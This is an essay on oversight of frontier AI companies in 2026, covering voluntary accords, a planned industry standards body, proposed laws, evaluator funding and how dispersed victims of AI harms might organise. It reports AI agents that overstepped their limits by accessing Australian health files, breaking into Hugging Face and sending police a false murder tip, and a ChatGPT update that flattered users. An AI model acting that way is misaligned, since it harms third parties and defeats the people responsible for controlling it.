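At least 47 large data centre projects in the United States met permit delays or organised local opposition during 2026, according to the research firm RegLayer, cited in TechRadar's *SpaceX plans massive $24 billion gas-powered Texas data center* (2026). People objected to pollution and to the effects on electricity prices and water. In the November midterm elections, voters in several parts of the country rejected data centre projects and measures by large margins, according to Harress. Musk responded that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing right now".

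In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt all approvals for data centres until the state passed a law to protect residents from them. She also promised to end their tax incentives and make them disclose how much electricity and water they use. She takes office in January 2027, so the pause has not begun. Voters choose a governor for many reasons, so her victory is weak evidence of what Texans think about data centres. Local votes on particular projects are better evidence because people were voting on a single question.

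These votes gave people more power than the residents of Boxtown had at a permit hearing, but a yes-or-no vote leaves little room to ask for cleaner turbines or a better water supply. A company can also look for a place where it expects a yes. SpaceX has proposed a $24 billion computing complex with 35 gas turbines in Starbase, Texas, a town that stands mostly on the company's land. The city commission was due to consider a development agreement and tax incentives on 9 December. Residents are entitled to a public hearing, as the people of Memphis were, but most of them work for SpaceX and would have to oppose their employer publicly if they objected.

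## Who checks frontier AI companies in 2026

People who live beside a data centre can sometimes get a hearing about its exhaust, but companies release new models without one. The public has to rely on the people who check a company's safety claims. These checkers may work for the company, for government, or for third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a company's models or examine its precautions. In the second half of 2026, companies and governments argued about which checkers to trust and how much power to give them.

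### Incidents and improvised controls

Several AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, took serious actions in 2026 that their developers had not intended. In June an OpenAI agent got into files linked to an Australian government health website. In July, during a security test, a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic had disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

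The US government had no settled way of dealing with models it considered dangerous. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable a new model, Fable 5, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. The federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could not offer a more stable process. Its director resigned in July after three months in the job (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

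### Evaluators with an employee's access

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) quotes his announcement that Anthropic would give third-party evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match this. In December the blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, noted OpenAI's announcement that it was allowing at least some form of embedded evaluator.

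Giving evaluators the same access as employees could be an improvement. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, July 2026) describes companies granting access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. An evaluator who first sees a model shortly before its release has little time to find problems, and the company has a reason not to delay the launch. Someone with an employee's access might notice a worrying result months earlier, or examine a model that the company uses only internally.

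However, a company that makes such a pledge still chooses its evaluators and can later abandon the pledge. Nguyen and colleagues suggest multi-year agreements that combine funding with access to internal models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

In November, six governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies agreed to permit some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. It was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

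### The White House accord of 29 September

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House on 29 September. The National Law Review describes its four layers of checks:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, looking for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into computer systems in unintended ways.
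2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees both sets of reports.

Banks and other large firms have used similar arrangements for years. The accord's weakness is that it is voluntary and does not define "independent". It sets no qualifications for auditors or methods for their tests, and it does not require companies to publish the results. The committee in the fourth layer consists of company directors, who have a duty to the company. The accord does not oblige them to delay a profitable model when an auditor finds a serious fault.

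The signatories met federal officials again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also said they would aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by 31 January.

A federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force started work in October, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. After Anthropic disclosed a false homicide tip, the task force told AI companies that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional", which made their voluntary commitments slightly less voluntary. VandeHei and Allen point out that the president had endorsed a voluntary system only weeks earlier.

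### SAFA and the brokers' regulator

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want a permanent body to write safety standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that they were planning one without government oversight, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. By 4 December there was no public sign that it had launched, and nobody had announced who would lead it.

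*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of the plan, lists four tasks for SAFA. It would support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting incidents, work out what the companies' earlier safety promises require in practice, and certify auditors. The companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December, so they will probably choose them before SAFA has decided what an auditor needs to know to be certified.

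The companies modelled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI companies had originally wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

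| | FINRA | SAFA, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Brokerage industry | AI companies |
| Board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Not announced |
| Government supervision | SEC can add to, change or delete its rules | None |
| Membership | Compulsory | Undecided |
| Enforcement | Binding rules, with appeals to the SEC and then the courts | Undecided |

SAFA would therefore copy FINRA's funding without its main safeguard. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) argues that self-regulation works for brokers only because the SEC oversees it. Thomas, who supports a FINRA for AI, also wants a federal supervisor. In his design, the supervisor could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the industry's rule was inadequate. That threat would matter because companies would usually rather write a rule themselves.

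The public also has less representation on FINRA's board than the term "public governor" suggests. A public governor is someone without a material business relationship with a member firm, so a retired official or an academic would qualify. Savers do not elect them. Public governors outnumber industry governors 12 to 10, so if one sided with industry, the vote would be tied, and if two did, industry would win. Nguyen and colleagues call the gradual version of this problem "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest over time. Thomas would require industry governors to approve each independent governor, which might produce a board that companies respect but would also let industry governors block a determined critic.

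Some AI companies object to the plan for other reasons. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. Both men have commercial reasons to oppose rules written by their competitors, but that doesn't make Gomez's complaint less reasonable.

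### Who might lead or advise SAFA

The reported candidates for chief executive, chair or scientific adviser include:

- two former White House advisers on technology, Sriram Krishnan, who served under Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who served under Biden
- a former secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice
- a venture capitalist, David Friedberg
- two specialists in AI safety, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano

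李 cautions that the working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. The group seems to have looked for standing in both parties, knowledge of business and national security, and technical skill, all of which SAFA would need.

None of the six is known mainly for representing workers, patients, consumers or people harmed by AI systems, or for work on discrimination or civil rights. All six have made their careers largely in the United States, although people almost everywhere use the three companies' models. The list may be incomplete, and SAFA could still add people with the missing backgrounds to its board.

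The two safety specialists also have ties that a strict conflict-of-interest rule would have to address. Barnes founded and runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates the companies' models, and SAFA might certify METR or compete with it. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. They know so much about frontier models partly because of these ties, and few people know as much without having similar ones.

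### Proposals in California and Congress

The accord and SAFA leave the final decision about a model with the company that made it. Several proposals from November and early December would let governments overrule the company.

On 18 November, California released a report, commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, on mandatory safety rules. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the rules would let the state order an emergency shutdown and "cap" recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor by itself. Over the following two weeks, members of Congress outlined or introduced three bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares.

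| Proposal | Who would check the models | What government could do |
|---|---|---|
| California report | Independent monitors at the companies | Order an emergency shutdown; cap recursive self-improvement |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release and limit the pace of development |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the licence that each new model would need |
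| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in controlling the pace of AI development, by letting CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve or how much computing power and other resources go into them. Federal specialists would make that decision, whereas Landemore and Tang want a global citizens' assembly to help settle much the same question. The specialists would at least answer to an elected government, unlike SAFA's staff.

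Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into force, and none of the three bills is likely to become law soon. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes about 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. VandeHei and Allen say Trump has no interest in new regulations, so a bill would need many Republican votes unless he changed his mind. California may move sooner because its governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to start work on the recommendations with the legislature in January.

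### Who pays the people who check

An organisation that pays for an evaluation can influence it without giving any instructions. Nguyen and colleagues compare company-funded evaluators to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the bonds they sold, so a strict agency risked losing customers to a more lenient one. An AI company hiring its own auditor under the accord could likewise shop around for a lenient one.

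Testing frontier models is so expensive that it is hard to fund without company money. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind whose July proposal led to the plan for SAFA, expects most of the funding to come from industry, since testers need large amounts of computing power. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. At that salary, the full amount would pay about 125 engineers for one year, leaving nothing for computers.

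Philanthropy is the main alternative. METR has declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access to their models and free computing credits. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from wealthy donors. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has been one of the largest funders of AI safety research and policy work. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy funded fellows, through another non-profit, who advised congressional offices and federal agencies on AI.

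The companies' own wealth may soon become a larger source of funding for AI safety groups. Before it went public, Anthropic pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund. The pledge would be worth $100 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion. Nobody has said that this money will go to AI safety groups, but a group that hopes for a grant may hesitate to criticise the company, because a lower share price would leave the fund with less to give.

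In November, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, signed a public statement attacking Anthropic. He wrote that numerous safety groups had privately agreed with it but felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding. He didn't name the groups, so nobody can check his claim, and he has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. His account is still plausible, because people who depend on a few donors will usually keep quiet without being threatened.

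Nguyen and colleagues would divide funding by task. Only non-industry money would fund decisions about what "safe" means, but companies could pay for shared testing equipment. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the tests. Thomas would instead charge firms that sell computing power a compulsory levy, within limits set by law, so that no single developer could threaten to withdraw its contribution. Either plan would be better than a company paying an auditor it had picked. Thomas's would probably raise more, but Nguyen and colleagues also want protected funding for assessments of effects on people's rights, such as privacy. This protected funding is the closest any of these plans comes to the grants that let residents near American waste sites hire their own advisers.

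### Specialists who disagree about who is a specialist

AI specialists do not agree on who the specialists are, which makes it harder to leave decisions to them. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, says the prediction that AI could destroy humanity "is not grounded on science". Christiano said in November that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Both men know a great deal about AI, though Huang also has a financial interest in it because Nvidia sells the chips.

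Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, conducted to find out how such disagreements arise. Only 21 per cent had heard of the term "instrumental convergence", which refers to the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to pursue certain other goals along the way, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. This is one of the oldest arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. Field also found that the experts least concerned about catastrophe tended to know the fewest concepts of this kind.

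Collins and Evans's view of expertise offers some support for the idea that the unconcerned experts are simply uninformed, since someone who builds excellent image-recognition software may never have studied the argument that AI is dangerous. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about the danger, so the worry may come first. An engineer can also understand that a system might resist being switched off without knowing what safety researchers call it. And 111 people are too few to represent a profession with many thousands of members.

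In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examine where such terms come from by studying the AI safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another. A newcomer may learn the vocabulary on a forum, get career advice from people who share its assumptions, and then win a prize judged by others who share them. Members take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they influence what officials hear about AI. Many hold moral views drawn from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and Ahmed and colleagues think these views are closely connected to the community's claims about risk.

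This gives outsiders a reason to ask which of the community's conclusions depend on its values, but it does not show that they are wrong. Every discipline trains newcomers in its own vocabulary and rewards work its senior members admire. The community had also warned for years that AI agents might pursue a goal in ways nobody had authorised, and in July OpenAI's agents did so.

Specialists also lack agreed methods. Nguyen and colleagues, one of whom was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, write that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models become too capable for the tests, results are reported without margins of error, and a certificate can go out of date as soon as the company changes the model. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that any new body describe its early findings as provisional, and the radiation scientists who visited Cumbria in 1986 would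 have done less damage if they had followed similar advice.

### Secrecy, speed and technical depth

Some of the work still has to stay with specialists. If testers discover that an unreleased model can break into software many hospitals use, they need to tell the software's maker at once, and nobody else until it has fixed the fault. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that a body with early access to every company's models would become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Each additional person with access would make it harder to protect.

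Panels of residents may also be too slow. Under Google's proposal, companies would submit a model for testing up to 30 days before release, while Snohomish County's assembly needed about a year. Residents would also find it hard to spot a test that a model had learned to cheat. The public may be safer with a skilled evaluator whose salary comes indirectly from the industry than with an independent one who misses the fault.

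These arguments apply to testing models and handling dangerous results. They are a much weaker defence of keeping everything confidential, since officials tend to classify more and more without limits on what they can classify. Nguyen and colleagues propose three tiers: public ratings, findings that only the company sees, and classified details. Public ratings would let people argue about whether a model was safe enough without learning how to misuse it.

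Technical expertise also has no bearing on some of the companies' decisions. Austin quotes Altman as saying that the world "should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". He may be right, but running an AI company doesn't qualify him to decide that for everyone else. Hassabis said on 4 December that deep questions about AI's impact "cannot be left to technologists alone". He spoke at Buckingham Palace, where King Charles was presenting AI principles to executives and investors, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

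### What Americans told pollsters

Opinion polls are the main evidence of what people outside such meetings want. Austin cites two from the autumn. She paraphrases a Wall Street Journal poll as finding that 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

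Quinnipiac's wording is useful because it mentions a downside, though without its size. People might answer differently if the standards delayed a new cancer drug by five years, or if they expected China to carry on regardless. The question also leaves open who would write the standards, and SAFA could claim to satisfy it. This omission may help explain why support was 29 points higher than for federal regulation, since some Americans want rules but distrust the federal government.

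If Austin's paraphrase is accurate, the question about a pause combined two issues. A person who only wanted to stop a nearby data centre had as much reason to agree as one who feared superintelligence. An NBC exit poll in November has a similar problem. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, but this does not show which of the two they had in mind or what they wanted done.

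The polls are still good evidence that most Americans would accept slower progress in return for more safety. That judgement about acceptable risk conflicts with their government's view of superintelligence development as a race it has to win. But a pollster can't tell a company how much to slow down, and people who answer in a few seconds have no chance to hear the other side or ask what a pause would involve.

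### The Medicare portal and the people outside

The incident in Australia involved an older website that provides statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that OpenAI's agent accessed both public and non-public files, and that the incident also affected other federal and state data. The public learned of it in late September, about three months later. Accounts of the incident don't describe harm to people who used the website, but until September those people could not ask whether it had harmed them.

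Officials then ran a rapid review across several agencies, led by the prime minister's department. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the government accepted the review's 18 recommendations. The recommendations include considering compulsory deadlines for reporting incidents and changes to criminal law. On the same day, 10 November, ministers announced plans for a regulator that could fine frontier AI companies and require them to allow independent evaluation.

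This response was quick and fairly tough, and most of it concerns what companies must tell the government. People who use public services could contribute something different. For example, a researcher who had used the old portal for years might have known how neglected it was. Ministers have now ordered a check of ageing systems across government to find such weaknesses. The government has not yet drafted the law or decided which companies it will cover, so it could still consult people who use public services.

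A Philadelphia police officer had to handle a tip about a murder that had not happened, and a false tip could also have sent officers to an innocent person's home. The White House has told companies to repair such harm, which leaves companies and officials to decide what counts as repair. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models do unintended things to third parties. An innocent person affected this way could then sue the company, as the NAACP sued xAI, without needing to be invited onto a committee.

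## Whether harm without a place changes who is heard

Anne Anderson suspected Woburn's water because she kept meeting other parents of sick children. People harmed by a frontier model are much less likely to meet each other. The Philadelphia officer who handled an AI system's false homicide tip has no reason to know anyone who used the Australian health website that an OpenAI agent got into. If the people AI harms are usually this scattered, what sociologists learned from studying farmers and neighbourhoods may not apply.

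| Case | Where harm fell | Who had direct experience | Who framed the question | Who paid for advice | What participants changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumbria | Hill farms | Farmers | Government scientists | Government, for its own scientists | Very little |
| Woburn and Norco | Homes near two wells and two Shell plants | Residents | Residents, then officials who set the standards | Harvard offered help; volunteers did the interviews | New health studies; Shell's offer to buy homes, in part |
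| AIDS drug trials | Patients across the country | Patients | Researchers, later with activists | Activists taught themselves | Trial rules, committee votes, earlier access to drugs |
| Cambridge | Nowhere yet; people feared an accident in the city | Nobody | City manager | City, if he approved | Extra safety rules, in law |
| Input run by AI companies | Users anywhere | Users | Companies | Companies | One principle for Claude 3; some OpenAI rules |
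| Official consultations | Whole countries | Varied, such as artists | Officials | Mostly the organisations that replied | Parts of the EU's code; little in the US |
| Citizens' assemblies | In Snohomish, users of county services | Some members | County and organisers | Foundations | 35 recommendations, but no law yet |
| xAI in Memphis | Near the turbines and downwind | Neighbours | Regulators | Non-profits and foundations | Fewer turbines and some pollution controls |
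| Checks on AI companies | Scattered people and organisations | Those whose systems or time the agents took | Companies and governments | Companies and philanthropists | Nothing; they had no formal part |

In these cases, whether the people harmed were in one place does not predict their influence well. The Cumbrian farmers all worked the same few hills and had very little effect, while AIDS patients in many cities changed how researchers test drugs. But nine cases can't settle the matter. Researchers study disputes that somebody noticed, so they miss scattered people who never found each other and never started one.

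### What scattered people lack

Living near a hazard can teach people things that specialists don't know, such as the state of Cambridge's old sewer pipes. The risk that a model will help someone make a pathogen isn't tied to a place, so nobody learns about it by living nearby. Even when a model harms its users directly, each user sees only her own conversations.

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in every 100,000 conversations. Someone who has 1,000 conversations with it in a year has about a 1 per cent chance of getting such advice, and if she does, she can't tell a recurring fault from a fluke. If 100 million people used the model that often, it would give dangerous advice about a million times a year. The company could find the pattern in its records, but a user couldn't see it from her own conversations.

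Scattered people also find it harder to organise. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation: people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it together (Olson, 1965, *The Logic of Collective Action*). In a large group, members benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they helped, and no member's help makes much difference (Olson, 2008), so each has a reason to leave the work to others, which economists call free-riding.

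Suppose a company saves $40 million a year by testing its models less. The extra errors cost each of its 50 million users $2 a year, or $100 million in total. A campaign costing $1 million could force the company to restore the tests, so the users as a group would gain $100 for every dollar they spent.

If a user's $10 donation raises the campaign's chance of success by one in 100,000, it is worth two thousandths of a cent to her. The company has $40 million a year to protect and can sensibly spend several million on lobbyists. It may well win, even though the users together lose far more than it gains.

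Suppose the same $100 million loss falls on 50 business customers instead. Each loses $2 million, so any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $1 million ahead. This is one reason organisations with a large stake are more heavily represented in consultations than the public is.

Olson thought large groups could organise, but only if organisers gave people some incentive to join, as Econlib explains. A union can offer legal help to members only, and in a small neighbourhood people may join because they would be embarrassed not to. A chatbot's users don't know who else uses it, so embarrassment won't work on them. Fear of a catastrophe doesn't remove the problem either. A person who thinks AI might kill her has far more than $2 at stake, but her $10 still barely changes the outcome.

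Scattered people also have no local government that can stop the activity. Cambridge's council could halt research within the city, and Shelby County could in principle refuse a permit for xAI's turbines, but neither could stop a company from releasing a model. National governments can, as the US Commerce Department showed when it made Anthropic disable a model. A resident of Cambridge had a much better chance of influencing a nine-member city council than an American has of influencing the Commerce Department.

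Most existing ways to complain about an automated decision are for individuals. Cohen and Suzor point out that a person can often appeal when a platform removes her post, and in some countries can ask for a human to review an automated decision, but people can rarely use these procedures as a group. Courts allow some group lawsuits, but claimants usually need an existing legal right, and in some countries they must show a concrete injury, which makes it hard to sue over a disaster that has not happened.

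### If everyone is affected

Many political theorists believe that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, traces the idea back at least to the Roman private law maxim "what touches all must be approved by all". The idea seems to offer a simple rule for choosing participants, which is to find and invite everyone a decision affects.

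The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the rule includes far more people than its supporters expect, and he restated the argument in *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011). Whom a decision affects depends on its outcome, but organisers have to choose the voters before the vote. It also depends on which options could have been on the agenda. A vote on whether to release a particular model seems to concern its likely users, but if the agenda could also have included a halt to all such models, the vote also concerns workers whose jobs they might replace and patients waiting for drugs they might help to discover.

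Goodin therefore thinks the principle has to cover everyone who would probably be affected by any possible outcome of any possible agenda. That would include nearly everyone in the world in nearly every decision. He accepts this as an ideal, but says it may be politically impossible and might even be undesirable in the world as it is. He thinks including people with nothing at stake does no harm, because if they vote only on their interests, they will vote at random and their votes will cancel out.

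A principle that includes eight billion people does not help an organiser decide who should fill 40 seats. Most people also have a small stake in AI rather than none, so their votes would not cancel out. For example, a model might warmly encourage every plan its users describe. Of a million users, 990,000 might enjoy this a little, while 10,000 who are prone to delusions become seriously ill. If everyone voted according to their interests, 99% would vote for the model.

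Warren argues that a person's claim to a say should grow with how much the decision affects her fundamental interests, by which he means her ability to govern and develop her own life. He points out that public services already work similarly, since only people with cancer are entitled to cancer treatment. On this test, the 10,000 people at risk of delusions have a much stronger claim than the others. Warren does not give a formula for turning stronger claims into votes or seats. He argues that where no institution is responsible for a harm, people should create one, and he gives the Paris climate agreement as an example of such a step.

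His test works well when a harm affects some people much more than others, but less well for a catastrophe that could kill people everywhere, because everyone's fundamental interests are then at stake and "affected" again includes the whole world. A lottery makes more sense there, since no group has a better claim to a seat than any other. A lottery would be a poor choice for the encouraging model, because an assembly of 100 drawn from its users would contain, on average, one person at serious risk.

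### Groups that share a job, a language or a use

People who live in different places can share a harm. In *Participatory AI?*, Young (2025) argues that AI developers should start with the people most likely to be harmed because of their identity, profession or social and economic status. She warns that a random sample may dilute these people's concerns with the opinions of others who have less at stake. She also accepts that methods built on long relationships with a community are hard to apply to a commercial system used by countless communities.

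Researchers have already found several such groups. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which the Mozilla Foundation asked volunteers to install a browser extension and report YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and people who did not speak English fared worst. Another project, FairFare, pooled pay data from ride-hailing drivers. Its figures helped the drivers organise and led to legislation. Neither system is a frontier model, but frontier models can also fail some groups more than others. A voice assistant that can't understand slurred speech will fail many people with cerebral palsy, wherever they live.

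People's risk from a model can also depend on what they use it for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged some to stop taking their medicines. That was far more dangerous for someone who relied on ChatGPT for advice about a psychiatric drug than for someone who used it to write emails.

"Proximity Principle, Adieu", a chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024), offers a reason why these groups might take on the political role that neighbourhoods once had. It argues that living close together mattered politically only because neighbours usually dealt with each other often, on many matters, with large effects and with some certainty. People can now have such dealings at a distance, so where they live is a poor guide to who should decide together. The Cumbrian case fits this, since the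 farmers' useful knowledge came from keeping sheep rather than from where they lived.

Scattered people have also organised, as the AIDS activists did, though those activists could build on existing gay organisations. Robodebt, Australia's unlawful welfare-debt scheme, is a better test because many of its victims were poor and had no such network. Cohen and Suzor list what exposed it: complaints to the department, a social media campaign, press coverage that began with a whistleblower, class actions and a series of official inquiries.

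Whether victims can recognise a harm may matter more for organising than whether they live close together. Everyone who received a Robodebt letter knew that something had happened to them and which department had sent it. AIDS patients knew that they were ill, and drivers can see what they earn. But a job applicant whom a model has wrongly ranked near the bottom sees only a rejection, or hears nothing, and may not know that the employer used a model. People in her position are hard to organise even if they live on the same street.

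Even after people find each other and organise, they need something that the other side wants. AIDS researchers needed patients for their trials. AI companies need users, but losing a few thousand usually does them little harm. Cohen and Suzor report that food delivery couriers and people doing small online tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk have protested against algorithmic control with limited success, and that companies listen more to groups that bring in a lot of revenue.

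They tentatively support laws that would let people bargain over their data through cooperatives. A cooperative of radiographers who supply labelled scans might have real bargaining power. One made up of people who once posted on a public forum would have little, because a company could train its model without their posts.

### Risks that nobody has experienced

Specialists usually have an advantage over the public when they can learn from past accidents, but they have no past AI catastrophes to learn from. Suppose companies have released 100 frontier models and none has caused a catastrophe. If each release carried a 3 per cent risk of one, 100 safe releases would still happen about one time in 20. Those releases therefore can't rule out a risk close to 3 per cent, which most people would consider appalling. They are even weaker evidence about the next model if it can do things none of the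 others could.

Neither specialists nor the public have experienced an AI catastrophe, but that does not make them equally competent to judge the risk. Unlike most members of the public, specialists can test whether a model can break into a computer system, explain how an accident might happen, and notice when someone else's explanation is wrong.

Technical knowledge can settle less of the decision when the risk is uncertain. If specialists could show that a release carried a risk of one in a billion, few people would object, and that finding would nearly decide the matter. But if their estimates range from one in 10,000 to one in 30, the decision depends mainly on how cautious to be under that uncertainty and what benefits would justify the risk. The residents of Cambridge faced a similar choice in 1976 and handled it reasonably well, though they had no local experience of the danger.

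### Environmental justice as a model for audits

In *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, Rakova and Dobbe (2023) propose applying lessons from the environmental justice movement to audits of algorithms. An audit usually examines data and a model, often with numerical measures of fairness. Rakova and Dobbe want auditors to treat the algorithm as part of a larger system that includes people and their natural surroundings, and to examine how each part affects the others.

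They give auditors a set of questions to ask. Some concern physical needs, such as whether a system changes people's access to water, food or energy. Others ask how its effects differ between communities, who gets to see the data about those effects, whose knowledge counts, and how much power the communities have to shape the audit itself. Rakova and Dobbe also make three recommendations:

- **Broaden what goes into an audit and open up what comes out.** Auditors should include neglected issues and marginal views, and should report several options with their uncertainties instead of a single verdict. One model is deliberative mapping, which researchers in Britain used to help specialists and citizens assess ways of dealing with radioactive waste.
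- **Provide redress.** People should be able to report a harm, challenge it and have it put right, whether or not they were the system's intended users.
- **Evaluate systems in particular places.** Communities where a system operates should be able to develop their own ways of auditing it.

This approach suits a data centre well. In Memphis, officials reviewed the turbines' exhaust without considering what the computers were for. An auditor using these questions would have looked at the turbines and Grok together and asked the people of Boxtown what to measure.

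The third recommendation is harder to apply to a model that people use in more than 150 countries, because no auditor can visit them all. An auditor could instead closely study a few groups that share a particular risk, such as people who ask about medicines in a language the model handles badly. If a company chose the groups, it could avoid the ones most likely to complain.

Frontier audits of this kind would also need a legal right to see the model and the records of the data centres it runs on, funding from outside the company under review, and a duty on the company to respond to the findings. Rakova and Dobbe cite a survey of 189 people involved in algorithmic audits, who named organisations' unwillingness to be audited and a lack of enforcement as their biggest problems. The White House accord of September 2026 does a little to address unwillingness, since its signatories agreed to hire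 auditors, but it does not address enforcement. Rakova and Dobbe say their ideas still need to be linked to existing policy and practice.

### Pooling reports from individuals

Dai and colleagues propose a way for scattered people to discover that they have the same problem. Anyone who has dealt with a particular AI system, or in some versions anyone close to such a person, could report a bad experience with it. An administrator would combine the reports over time and look for patterns. If a pattern met some condition, such as an unusually high rate of harm in one group, the administrator would act, for example by withdrawing a new version of the model or starting a legal case.

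The main example is the American system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines. During the COVID-19 vaccinations, individual doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis of the pooled reports helped show that the extra risk was mostly in younger men, which no single doctor could have established from a few patients.

Collecting reports achieves much less if nobody combines them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. Academics who studied the complaints together found worrying trends, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from such analysis.

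Users already report AI problems informally on social media. After OpenAI's April 2025 update, so many people posted examples of ChatGPT's flattery that the company withdrew the update within about a week. Reddit posts about people who had developed spiritual delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT brought no such quick response. Dai and colleagues accept that this problem was harder to fix, but suspect that the response was also slower because Reddit is better at showing individual stories than at showing how common they are. Funny or shocking faults also get more attention on social media, so a dull fault that affects a small group can go unnoticed.

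A reporting system could find rare faults even if few people used it. In the earlier example, a model gave dangerous advice roughly a million times a year. If one in 1,000 of those cases led to a report, the administrator would have about 1,000 reports of the same fault each year.

Such reports are much less reliable as a measure of who suffers most. Suppose a model harms 1,000 English speakers and 5,000 Bengali speakers, and one in 100 of the English speakers reports it but only one in 1,000 of the Bengali speakers does. The administrator would receive ten reports in English and five in Bengali, and might conclude that English speakers had the bigger problem. People can also flood a system with false reports. Statisticians have methods for estimating differences in reporting rates, but Dai and colleagues say that only a real system would show how people behave.

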